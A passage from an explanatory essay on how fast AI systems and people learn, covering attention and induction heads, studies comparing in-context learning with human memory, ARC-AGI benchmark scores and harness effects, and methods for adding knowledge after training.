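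The new networks trained faster or ended up more accurate on all seven datasets, which included web text, children's stories, code and mathematics. Curves learned from text also tended to help with code, but those learned from mathematics made the networks worse at language. On individual types of mathematics question, accuracy rose by 3.5 to 7.5 percentage points. Curves learned from tokens in scrambled order were of little use, so the useful ones must have captured something about structure. The networks had at most 120 million parameters, and nobody knows whether the benefit would last in much larger ones.

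All of these methods need computation beforehand, to process the thousands of artificial languages or to run the automata or the networks that shape the curves. In people, evolution or earlier learning could have done the equivalent work. The genome could easily hold Teney's curves, but it is too small to list starting weights like McCoy and Griffiths's for a whole brain.

Whether such a prior counts as a component depends on what it does during learning. After McCoy and Griffiths's meta-learning or Lee's automata, the network has the same parts as before and changes its weights in the same way. It only starts with better weights, as the prior-knowledge view describes. EfficientZero V2's search and stored record are different because they keep working during learning and do things that gradual weight changes don't. Relational attention is harder to classify. It is a new part, but its effect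 is to make some patterns easier to learn, and an ordinary network might acquire the same preference through training.

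## How language models learn from examples in the prompt

EfficientZero V2 learns a game quickly partly because it keeps an exact record of its past play. A language model also has an exact record of the text in its prompt, and it can use a made-up word from that text after seeing it once. If the human brain's extra component is a fast memory, language models may already have a version of it. Whether they do depends on how they find things in their prompts and how they learn to do so.

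### Attention as a lookup

A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers, which every layer revises. The layers contain attention heads, small units that move information from one token to another. At each position, a head calculates three shorter lists:

- a query, which describes what information would be useful here;
- a key, which describes what information this position has;
- a value, which is the information itself.

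The head compares the current query with the key of every token so far, by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products. A high total means a good match. The head then converts these scores into weights that add up to 1:

weight of an item = e^(its score) ÷ sum of e^(score) over all items

For example, one of four items matches and scores 4, while the other three score 0. Since e⁴ is 54.6 and e⁰ is 1, the matching item gets 54.6 ÷ 57.6, or about 95% of the weight, and the others get less than 2% each. The head adds up the values in these proportions, so its output is almost the same as the matching item's value.

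In the network with three inputs, learning a new answer damaged an old one because both used the same weight. A prompt doesn't have this problem, because each new token adds its own key and value and leaves the earlier ones unchanged. But the head still has to divide its attention weight among all the items. With 999 non-matching items instead of three, a matching item with a score of 4 would get only 5% of the weight, and it would need a score of about 10 to get 95% again. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, also found interference in practice, though perhaps for other reasons. The model had more trouble using longer prompts, so they cut the largest sets of documents to an eighth of their size.

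### How an induction head works

Training determines what each head matches and what it copies. One common result is an induction head, which makes whatever followed a token earlier more likely to follow it again. Suppose a story has mentioned a Dr Quill once, and the text now ends with "Dr". If each word is one token, the process is:

1. In an early layer, one head adds to each token a record of the token before it. The numbers for "Quill" now also show that "Dr" came just before.
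2. In a later layer, the induction head turns the current token, "Dr", into a query and compares it with these records.
3. The record at "Quill" matches, so "Quill" gets most of the weight.
4. The head copies "Quill" into the prediction, which makes it much more probable as the next token.

This works without changing any weights, even if the name never appeared in the training data. Some networks do the same thing in a different order, where the first head finds the earlier "Dr" and records its position, and the second copies what is at the next position.

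In 2022, Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic reported that induction heads form suddenly, early in training, and that models become much better at using earlier text as this happens. Single-layer networks, which can't form these heads, showed no such jump. They also found heads that match tokens by meaning, for example between a sentence and its translation. Such heads could help a model continue a pattern with new content, but for large models, most of the evidence linking induction heads to in-context learning was correlational.

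### A comparison with human recall

When people study a list of words and recall it in any order, each word tends to bring back its neighbours. Someone who has just recalled the seventh word is more likely to say the sixth or eighth next than the second, and the eighth is more likely than the sixth. Li, Benna and colleagues (2024), in *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory*, compared this pattern with the way induction heads distribute their attention. They used an established model of human recall, in which each word enters a slowly changing mental context:

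new context = ρ × old context + β × current word

In a simple case where β is 0.7, the latest word has a strength of 0.7 in the context, the one before it 0.5, and the one before that 0.36. The model links each word to the context it appeared in. Recalling a word brings back its context, which resembles the contexts of nearby words. Later words have an advantage because a word enters the context only after it appears. If β is 1, the context contains only the latest word, and the model recalls the list in perfect order, much as an ideal induction head would.

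The researchers gave language models the same random series of tokens twice and measured where each attention head attended during the repeat. Across 12 language models, the recall model fit the attention patterns of the strongest induction heads with an average error of about 0.1, compared with 1.0 for a bell curve with the same number of parameters. The best-fitting values of β were similar to those for people.

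Li and colleagues then switched off the 10% of heads that best fitted the recall model. This made most of the language models worse at using earlier text than switching off the same number of random heads did. But other heads may compensate for missing ones, and the heads that fit the recall model may matter for reasons unrelated to their resemblance to human memory.

Recalling a word list is only a small part of remembering events. Someone who remembers a dinner from last month retrieves one evening out of thousands, long after she stopped thinking about it. Attention is more like looking back through a page than remembering it, because all the text in the prompt is still available. An attention head compares its query with all of that text at once and returns a blend of the information there.

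The way each system stores information is a less important difference. The brain changes connections, while a transformer keeps a list of keys and values, but both methods can give similar results. If a network stores each item by strengthening the connections between its key k and its value v, a query q returns

(q·k₁)v₁ + (q·k₂)v₂ + …

where q·k is the same score that attention calculates. Li and colleagues show that the recall model learns in this way. Attention adds the exponential step, which strongly favours the best match. Suppose the right item scores 10 and a similar one scores 6. Without the exponential, the wrong item contributes 60% as much as the right one, but with it, the wrong item gets less than 2% of the weight. The separate codes in the hippocampus seem to reduce the same kind of confusion.

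### Which training data produce in-context learning

Language models learn to use examples in a prompt although their developers train them only to predict text. To find out why, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022, *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*) trained small transformers on sequences of handwritten characters from Omniglot. Each sequence contained eight characters with their labels, followed by a ninth whose label the network had to predict. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so the network could memorise the label in its weights. If the ninth character had already appeared in the sequence, the network could also look up its label there. The researchers then tested the network on sequences with four examples each of two new characters, arbitrarily labelled 0 and 1.

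The networks learned to use the examples only if characters in the training data came in bursts, with the same one often appearing several times in a sequence, and if there were many different characters, each of them rare. Bursts make it useful to look back at earlier examples, and having many rare characters makes memorising them slow. In-context learning improved as the researchers raised the number of characters from 100 to 1,600. It also improved when a character could have different labels in different sequences, as a word can have different meanings.

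Ordinary language has these properties. A surname may be absent from a thousand pages and then appear ten times on one. A child's experience is probably similar. A parent who points out a giraffe at the zoo is likely to say "giraffe" several times in the next few minutes. Chan and colleagues suggest that such patterns could help infants become fast learners.

The type of network mattered too. The researchers tried two kinds of recurrent network, which read one item at a time and keep a fixed-size summary. Neither did better than chance on the new characters, even with the same number of parameters as the transformer and many settings tried.

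Later studies found in-context learning in other networks. *MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks* (Tong and Pehlevan, 2024) reports that simple networks without attention did about as well as transformers on small artificial tasks, given the same computing power. *Gated recurrent neural networks discover attention* (2023) reports that some recurrent networks can learn the same solution as a simple form of attention when they have to infer a relationship from pairs of numbers. Attention therefore isn't the only way to get in-context learning, although transformers seem to develop it more reliably.

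### Giving people the same kind of training

*Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks* (Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield, 2026) adapted this type of experiment for people. Participants saw a ring of seven pictures and seven digits, with a copy of one of the pictures in the centre, and chose the digit that went with it. The correct digit was always three steps clockwise from the matching picture in the ring. Nobody explained this rule, but participants saw the correct answer after each attempt. They could work out the rule or memorise the digit for each picture.

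The researchers varied how often the central pictures repeated over 150 training trials. One group saw a different picture every time, while another saw the same picture in 139 of the trials. The researchers then used new pictures to test whether people had learned the rule, and old pictures, with no copy in the ring, to test whether they remembered the digits. Guessing would be correct 10% of the time.

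| Training | Learner | New pictures | Old pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different picture each time | People | 86% | 7% |
| A different picture each time | Transformers | About 100% | Chance |
| Mostly one picture | People | 17% | 97% |
| Mostly one picture | Transformers | Near chance | Almost 100% |

The 97% is easy to explain, because that group had little more than one picture to remember. The 7% is more surprising, because these people had seen each picture once with the correct digit but remembered almost none of the pairs. They had little reason to memorise the pairs once they knew the rule, but the result shows that healthy people don't automatically remember every association they see once.

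When training mixed varied and repeated pictures equally, 17 of 50 people and about 31 of 50 transformers learned both the rule and the digits. Chan and colleagues had found that an intermediate amount of repetition seemed to produce both kinds of learning. Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield tried the same type of distribution, but some of their networks learned one way and some the other, so the average across networks was misleading.

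The order of training affected people and transformers differently. People learned the rule better when the varied pictures came first, and they remembered the repeated pictures equally well in either order. Transformers forgot whichever strategy they had learned first.

In another experiment, participants moved a small clear window over a blurred display, so the researchers could see where they looked. Those who had trained on varied pictures usually found the matching picture and then moved to the digit three steps away. The transformer used an induction head, which also works in two steps. But it linked every picture to its digit before searching for the matching picture, while people searched first and then looked up a single digit.

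People and transformers adopt similar strategies, but they don't need similar amounts of training. Each transformer trained on 640,000 sequences (5,000 batches of 128), while people had 150 trials. The transformers may have learned the task long before training ended, and people already knew what "clockwise" means and that puzzles have hidden rules. We therefore can't tell from this experiment whether people also have a better learning mechanism.

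### Fast and slow learning in one network

Psychologists often explain quick rule learning and slow practice as the work of two separate systems. Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2025), in *Parallel trade-offs in human cognition and neural networks*, argue that a single network can do both. (This is Michael J. Frank of Brown University, not the Stanford psychologist who estimated how many words children hear.)

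Their explanation depends on how errors change the weights. During training, the push that raises the score of the correct answer is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gave that answer. The push is 0.02 if the network works out the answer from its context with a probability of 0.98, and 25 times larger if the probability is only 0.5. Successful in-context learning therefore leaves less error to change the weights.

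Russin and colleagues tested this with a task other researchers had given to people. The learner has to place coloured animals on a five-by-five grid, where colour determines the column and animal type determines the row. She sees the positions of nine combinations and has to work out the other 16. When related examples were grouped together, such as all the blue animals followed by all the alligators, 47 of 58 people could do this, compared with only 36 of 60 when the order was random.

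A transformer with random initial weights learned the nine examples through slow training but couldn't place the other animals. It did better when the examples came in random order, because when they were grouped, the second group overwrote the first. The researchers then trained another transformer on 12,000 similar tasks. This one could place new combinations almost perfectly from nine examples in its context, and like people, it did better when related examples came together. Brown University's *Researchers uncover similarities between human and AI learning* (2025) compares this training to learning many board games, which makes a new one easier to learn.

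The researchers acknowledge that the network preferred related examples grouped together because the practice tasks always presented them that way. But GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 showed the same preference without special practice. Both also did much worse when the researchers rotated the grid so that colour and animal no longer matched rows and columns.

Next, the researchers blocked some of the network's access to the examples in its context. The network learned more slowly and made more errors, but later remembered the positions better without the examples. Similarly, when people have more to keep in mind while learning, they learn more slowly but remember more later.

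Russin and colleagues compare the prompt to working memory, which depends partly on the prefrontal cortex at the front of the brain, while Chan and colleagues compare it to the hippocampus. Neither comparison fits well, because a prompt holds far more than working memory does, and the model, unlike the hippocampus, retains nothing once the prompt is gone.

Russin's network has no memory that both forms quickly and lasts, so it resembles the amnesic patient H.M. Most people can later remember a fact they understood immediately, and learning from errors doesn't by itself explain how.

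### Learning to combine new words

Someone who understands "dogs chase cats" can also understand "cats chase dogs". As Griffiths and colleagues recount, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that traditional neural networks couldn't explain this ability, because nothing in their design ensures that a network able to process the first sentence can also process the second. A system that combines symbols by rules has this ability automatically.

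In 2023, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested whether a network could learn through practice to work out new instructions from a few examples. They first taught 25 people a tiny language by showing them 14 instructions and the coloured circles each one produced. For example, "dax" meant a red circle and "lug" a blue one, while "dax kiki lug" meant blue followed by red. "Zup" appeared only by itself and meant a yellow circle. A participant who realised that "kiki" reverses the order could work out that "zup kiki dax" means red followed by yellow. People got about 81% of the new instructions right.

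Lake and Baroni then trained a transformer with about 1.4 million parameters on 100,000 small problems of this kind, each with different rules or word meanings. For each problem, the network had to use the examples in its context to interpret new instructions. It got about 82% right on the language that people had learned. It also made some of the same mistakes as people, such as replacing each word with one circle in order, partly because the researchers had included typical human errors in the training answers.

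The result weakens the claim that combining new words requires a built-in mechanism for symbols. Griffiths and colleagues add that people don't combine words with perfect consistency either, and that networks trained through meta-learning match the variety of human answers better than purely symbolic models do. But Lake and Baroni's network couldn't reliably combine words in ways it hadn't practised. Children also combine words every day, but they don't get the training the network had, which was thousands of artificial languages with the answers supplied.

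### The same facts in the prompt and in the weights

In Han and McClelland's chess experiment, fine-tuned models remembered the statements but drew few conclusions from them. Lampinen, McClelland and colleagues compared fine-tuning with prompting on a wider range of problems. They mainly used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024.

One set of problems described fictional celebrities in sentences such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*". The test gave the description and asked for the name. The model was almost always right when all the training sentences were in its prompt, but almost always wrong after fine-tuning on the same sentences. It did worse than guessing because it always chose a name that had come after a description in other training sentences.

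The model fails to reverse the fact because next-token training makes the description more probable after the name, but doesn't automatically make the name more probable after the description. When the sentence is in the prompt, an attention head can match the description and retrieve information about the name that earlier layers attached to the description.

Prompting had a smaller advantage over fine-tuning when the facts supported one another. The researchers described an imaginary world with 110 categories of animals and objects, using made-up words but copying many relationships from the real world. Fine-tuned models could now infer the reverse of some facts, perhaps because other facts implied the same answer. Prompting still worked better overall, but neither method did well when the only information given about a new category was the larger category it belonged to. A child who learns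 that a shoebill is a bird will probably assume it has wings, but the models did poorly at this kind of inference. The unfamiliar words and long prompts may have made it harder.

Lampinen and colleagues also put the original documents in the model's prompt, asked it to write rephrasings, reversals and further inferences, and fine-tuned it on this text together with the originals. This model did much better than one fine-tuned on the originals alone, and in many tests it did better than a model given the documents in its prompt. The method needed more computation but no additional facts from outside.

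Replay has a similar role in the theory of complementary learning systems, but here the model generates new conclusions as well as repeating its input.

### Whether prediction is enough

In-context learning weakens one argument for the component view. A transformer trained only by prediction, with no second learning rule, can learn to use a new word after one example. It is still a language-model-like system by the definition used here.

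A supporter of the component view can reply that developers supplied the missing component when they designed the transformer. Attention gives the network a searchable record of its recent input, which Griffiths and colleagues compare with the way a computer retrieves information from memory. The recurrent networks in Chan's experiment also trained by prediction, but they never learned from the examples in a sequence. Other networks can learn from such examples without attention, but every learner needs some way to keep its examples available. A simple network, for instance, doesn't have to remember them if it receives them all at once.

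This reply is right that prediction alone doesn't guarantee fast learning. But it also means that language models have at least some fast memory, as people do. Those who hold the component view would have to explain what the brain's fast memory does that a prompt can't, such as preserving what a person learns after she moves on to something else.

The amount of training is a more serious problem for anyone who thinks prediction explains human learning. Induction heads in Olsson's study needed billions of tokens to form, as the BabyLM results would suggest. That is at least 40 times Frank's highest estimate of the number of words a five-year-old has heard. If a child also had to hear billions of words before she could learn in context, in-context learning couldn't explain how she learns a first language from so little speech.

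But the number of words may be the wrong measure. Chan's networks developed in-context learning from handwritten characters, and Lake and Baroni's developed it from artificial languages, so ordinary text isn't necessary. A child might develop it from patterns in what she sees, hears and touches, before she knows many words. Evolution could also have supplied part of the ability, because the first step of an induction head only has to link each item to the one before it, which is simple enough for a genome to specify.

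Researchers could test the first possibility by training a transformer on continuous recordings of everything a child sees and hears, then showing it an unfamiliar object and naming the object once. If the network could then use the name correctly, that would show that a child's ordinary experience is enough to produce fast learning in a predictive system. A failure would be hard to interpret if the recordings were as short as Vong's.

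## Current AI systems on unfamiliar tasks and lasting new skills

Researchers can also give a trained AI system a task it has probably never seen and measure how much experience it needs to learn the task. Like counting the hours a teenager needs to learn to drive, this tests how quickly an experienced learner picks up one more skill.

### What the ARC-AGI tests measure

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, designed the best-known tests of this kind. In 2019 he argued that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, because developers can bring a system to almost any level of skill by supplying enough training data. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system learns new skills, given what it already knows.

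Each puzzle in Chollet's first test, now known as ARC-AGI-1, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. One hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. For instance, the rule might be to fill every closed loop with yellow. The solver then gets one more grid and has to apply the rule to it, with every square correct. The rules differ from puzzle to puzzle, and Chollet tried to use only ideas that everyone acquires early, such as objects, counting and symmetry.

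ARC Prize, a non-profit organisation that Chollet co-founded, released harder puzzles in the same format in March 2025 as ARC-AGI-2. ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, consists of 135 small games without instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the scoring rule for each level:

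score = (person's actions ÷ model's actions)², up to a maximum of 1

A model that takes ten times as many actions as the person scores 1%. Time spent thinking doesn't count, so the score depends on how much experience with the game the model needs, which is a form of sample efficiency. The person used for comparison is the second-best of ten first-time players, so typical players score well below 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates 48% for the average human tester.

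### How fast the scores rose

In mid-2025, the best model that ARC Prize listed on ARC-AGI-2 scored 8.6%. By December, the leading commercial model scored 37.6% at $2.20 a puzzle, according to an ARC Prize post copied on Longterm Wiki. The company Poetiq built a system around Google's Gemini 3 Pro that repeatedly refined its answers. This system scored 54% at $30 a puzzle.

Every leading model scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 when the benchmark was released. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Claude Opus 5 raised the record from 7.8% to 30.2% in July 2026. Six weeks later, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave two scores for OpenAI's new model, one for each way of running the test. The latest figures below are from ARC Prize's *Results*.

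| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | Claude Opus 4 | 8.6% | |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | |
| March 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | | 0.37% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | | 62.7% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, provider-adapter harness | | 99.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | 100% |

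Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 also scored above 97% on ARC-AGI-3 in November. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* includes results from both harnesses, so the November scores may not show progress over Astra's 62.7%.

Some smaller models do well on one test and badly on the other. Inkling 2 Small, from the company Thinking Machines, solved 81.7% of ARC-AGI-2 but scored 2.55% on the games. These models are apparently much better at inferring a rule from examples that someone else has chosen than at finding out what to do by acting.

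### Why Astra has two scores

A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. It describes the state of the game to the model, carries out the model's chosen move, and determines what the model sees before the next move. What the harness includes matters because it is a language model's only record of earlier moves.

ARC Prize's standard harness works the same way with every company's model. The model chooses which notes to carry forward through the game, but loses the private reasoning that produced them. The provider-adapter harness also keeps this reasoning. When the record gets too long, this harness replaces the older parts with a summary, a process developers call compaction.

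TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to "none". That is well above its best score with the standard harness, so more thinking about each move doesn't explain the difference. The adapter run that scored 99.9% also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000. TNW adds that many reports, including its own, compared the 99.9% with an older model's 7.8%, although the older model used the standard harness.

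OpenAI had found a similar effect in July with that older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness at the time discarded the model's reasoning after every move, and dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much. With the official harness, the model had been working out the game again before each move, because it could see its earlier moves but not the reasoning behind them.

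According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepted general-purpose settings of this kind as long as testers report them and their cost. He ruled out harnesses designed for the test itself, and an earlier trial with Duke University had shown why. With a harness written by hand for one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on that game and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

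Astra's weights were the same in both runs, so the improvement came from a better record of its own thinking. This supports the idea that memory speeds up learning, at least during a single game.

### What a high score leaves open

ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and compared the number of moves Astra made with the number made by the median player who completed each level. With the adapter, Astra used fewer moves on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. So a current AI system can learn an unfamiliar game with less experience than a typical person needs. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their advantage over AI for longer.

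The comparison is somewhat unfair to people. They received $115 for a 90-minute session and $5 for each game they completed, so they had a reason to finish quickly but none to use fewer moves. A model can think for a long time before each move without lowering its score. Computing for the run that scored 99.9% cost at least $170 a game, because 25 of the 135 games are public and so at most 110 can have been in Astra's test. People cost about $13 a game, before bonuses.

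Repeated attempts are less likely to explain the score. ARC Prize planned to stop a model at five times the number of attempts a person needed, and the squared formula gives trial and error almost no credit well before that limit. ARC Prize also reports the best score from six reasoning settings, but all six scored at least 96.7% with the adapter.

Training on similar games is harder to rule out. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 was public, so it could have trained the model on such games without seeing the test. The Decoder compares Opus 5's ARC-AGI-3 results with those on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, where the model improved much less over its predecessor. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a Witness game with common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than the older model on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.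 Ning thinks this pattern fits training on similar games. Astra also came out months after the format was known, so it could have had the same kind of training.

Learning a new game would still be real learning if the system had practiced on similar ones. Harlow's monkeys needed about 250 problems before they could learn a new one from a single trial, and most of ARC Prize's human testers had presumably played video games. But a score that depends on such practice is evidence of good prior knowledge, and only weak evidence of how much experience it took to acquire that knowledge.

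People also bring visual knowledge to these tests. They see the grid as a picture and notice shapes immediately, while the model in OpenAI's experiments received each frame as text. In 2025, Keya Hu and colleagues trained small vision networks from scratch on ARC-AGI-1 puzzles presented as images, without any text, then trained them further on each puzzle's examples. The networks solved 60.4% of the puzzles, about as many as an average person. Some of what looks like abstract reasoning in these puzzles may therefore be perception, and people might do far worse if they had to read the grids as rows of numbers.

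Astra's notes, which suggest how it plays, use a compact shorthand it made up for a game's objects, their rules and its planned moves. In a separate trial where it could run code, it wrote programs for each game, including one that checked its predictions against what happened. EMPA, the agent that learned Atari-style games in minutes, described rules in a language its developers had to supply, whereas Astra devised its own. Tenenbaum's argument that intelligence needs world models could still be right, but a system that began by predicting text can evidently build simple ones. ARC Prize doesn't consider Astra an AGI, because the games are small and have fixed rules and definite goals.

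### How often a model must meet a fact

To keep what it has learned from a game, Astra needs either saved text or further training.

Language models learn facts slowly during training. Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, trained eight models of 172 million to 432 million parameters on about five billion tokens of Wikipedia. They counted how many sentences mentioned both halves of a fact, such as the Boeing 747 and its manufacturer, then had the models rank possible answers. The models were right 26% to 33% of the time on facts that appeared fewer than 1,024 times, and 79% to 89% of the time on more common facts.

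The researchers don't give a number of exposures at which a model has learned a fact, because it can often guess one fact from others. Instead they fitted a curve:

chance of a correct answer = 1 − 0.88/(1 + x)^α

x is the number of times the fact appeared, and α, which ranged from 0.084 to 0.120, measures how efficiently the model learns. The curve gives every model a 12% chance of being right with no exposures. One exposure raises this to 19% for the best model. The best model needs about 110 exposures to reach a 50% chance, and the worst needs about 840. These numbers are rough, since a sentence can mention two things without stating the fact that connects them, and the curve underestimates how often the models were right about the most common facts.

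That range includes the 335 trials that H.M. would have needed for his eight rare words. The similarity may be a coincidence, because learning definitions in a laboratory is very different from encountering facts scattered through an encyclopedia. But it fits the theory of complementary learning systems.

Within each of the four designs, the version with roughly twice as many parameters got 2 to 4 percentage points more of the rare facts right. The scale view predicts improvement, but gains of this size would have to continue through a great many doublings to reach human performance. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li found in 2024 that models could store about two bits of knowledge per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact, but about one bit after 100.

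### Adding knowledge after training

Developers could avoid this slowness by training a released model intensively on each new fact, but that damages its older knowledge. Continual learning is the attempt to keep teaching a system new things without this damage.

One approach is to change very few weights. In 2025, Jessy Lin and colleagues at Meta used a network with a large table of memory slots, only a few of which are active for each token. To teach it new facts, they changed only the slots that the network used much more for those facts than for ordinary text. Standard fine-tuning on the same facts lowered the model's score on older general-knowledge questions by 89%. Their method taught the facts equally well but lowered the score by only 11%. The separate codes in the hippocampus seem to protect its memories in the same way.

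Another approach is to help a model learn more from each text. Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT (2025) had a model read a passage, write out some of its implications, and fine-tune itself on what it had written. They used reinforcement learning to reward implications that improved its later answers. The model then correctly answered 47% of questions about the passage without having it in view, up from 32.7% before any fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on the passage alone raised the score only to 33.5%. But when the model learned one passage after another, it began to forget the earlier ones.

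Developers can also leave the weights unchanged and save text outside the model. Qizheng Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a model keep a growing list of strategies and revise it after each task. On tasks that involved using software, this worked about 10% better than other ways of improving the prompt. A saved list can last indefinitely, and a single experience can add to it, so AI systems now have a durable memory in the simplest sense. But the model still has to find the right note and interpret it with the same weights. That may be enough for a new fact or a tip about a program, though Byrnes would expect it to fail with a whole new subject such as linear algebra.

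A person can learn a card game in one evening, play it better a week later and use what she learned in other games. Each of these methods does only part of this so far.

### Whether every new skill needs its own mountain of data

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel argues that models remain inefficient learners even after pretraining. A programmer doesn't need 100 professors to learn another programming language, but AI companies pay hundreds of experts or more for each new skill. The experts work through examples, explain their reasoning and write grading criteria. Patel points to job advertisements for people who can turn old documents into well-formatted Word files, and to a data industry that earns billions of dollars a year. During reinforcement learning, a model may attempt a single task hundreds or thousands of times, while a student does a textbook problem once or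 twice.

He also cites as evidence how quickly developers of open models catch up, which he estimates takes about four months. Competitors can copy data by collecting a leading model's answers, but they can't see its training methods. If those methods were the main source of progress, he argues, catching up should take longer.

This evidence shows what companies buy, which may be more than a model needs. The essay Byrnes was answering in the online discussion of driving gives the usual reply, that companies try to minimise cost and fresh text has usually been cheaper than methods that extract more from each page. Patel accepts part of this, noting that a company can afford to train a model very inefficiently because it trains the model once and spreads the expense over billions of sessions.

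The reply explains why companies train models on trillions of words better than it explains why they hire experts. Web text costs almost nothing, but experts are expensive, and a company that could teach a model a skill with ten examples would save a great deal of money. But companies also want a model that handles almost every customer's document correctly, and much of the expert data may go towards the last improvements in reliability. Nobody has published a measurement of how few examples a large pretrained model needs to match an ordinary employee at a new skill.

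Models also learn some things without any new training data. The same essay says, without citing a study, that a leading model often picks up a new notation from one example and uses an unfamiliar programming interface after reading its documentation. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol beat a challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after the model's training data ended. The game is a sequel, so the model may already have known a good deal about the first game.

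In a more controlled test in 2024, Google gave Gemini 1.5 Pro a grammar, a dictionary and about 400 translated sentences in Kalamang, a language that has fewer than 200 speakers and hardly appears online. The model translated into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same materials, but it was worse than that person at translating from Kalamang. Seth Aycock and colleagues later found that nearly all the benefit of such a grammar book came from its example sentences rather than its explanations, whereas a student who is good at languages would expect to learn from both.

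Patel is right about skills that companies need a model to have permanently and perform reliably, but his claim is too broad if it includes what a model can do when given a manual.

### If engineers matched human sample efficiency

If engineers built a system that learned language from the amount of experience a child gets and kept new skills after a few examples, the implications for the three views would depend on how they built it.

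If researchers enabled a language model to learn lasting new skills from few examples by adding a memory, they could then remove the memory and see which abilities disappeared. A large loss would show that this network needs a separate store, as the brain does under the component view. But if the system still had to pretrain on trillions of words, the memory would explain only how it adds to what it already knows.

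If engineers succeeded simply by making an ordinary network much larger and training it on 200 million words, the scale view would be right about such networks, and the Chinchilla formula would be wrong about very large ones. The engineers would have to keep the training method the same, since Kim and colleagues found that larger models needed different settings to benefit from their size.

A change in training could support either of the other views. Better starting weights would favour the prior-knowledge view, while a new learning rule that worked from random weights would favour the component view.

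Much current progress comes from a third kind of change, spending more computation on each example. Zitong Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write new documents related to those it already had, then added those new documents to its training text. This gave up to about 60% of the improvement that 20 times as much real text would have given. Danijar Hafner and colleagues' Dreamer 4 (2025) learned to find diamonds in Minecraft without playing the game during training. It built a world model from 2,500 hours of recordings and practised inside that model.

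Byrnes doubts that such methods explain human learning. A person replaying a memory or imagining a chess game is mostly not paying attention to her surroundings, so rehearsal takes time she could spend getting new data. Another participant suggested that people might run many simulations unconsciously and much faster than real time, which Byrnes finds implausible. The hippocampus does replay events several times faster than they happened, often during sleep, but nobody has shown that the brain rehearses nearly as much as these programs do.

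Even an AI system that fully matched human learning wouldn't show how people learn. Bayesian program learning and the later networks that outperformed it recognised handwritten characters in quite different ways, so they can't all work as a person does. Engineers can also use exact records, thousands of simulated games and whole libraries of text, none of which a child has. To argue that the brain uses the same solution as an AI system, researchers would have to compare how the two fail. If a system's fast memory works like the hippocampus, then removing it should leave old knowledge intact. The system should then learn new facts only through long repetition, but forget them no faster than it did before the removal.
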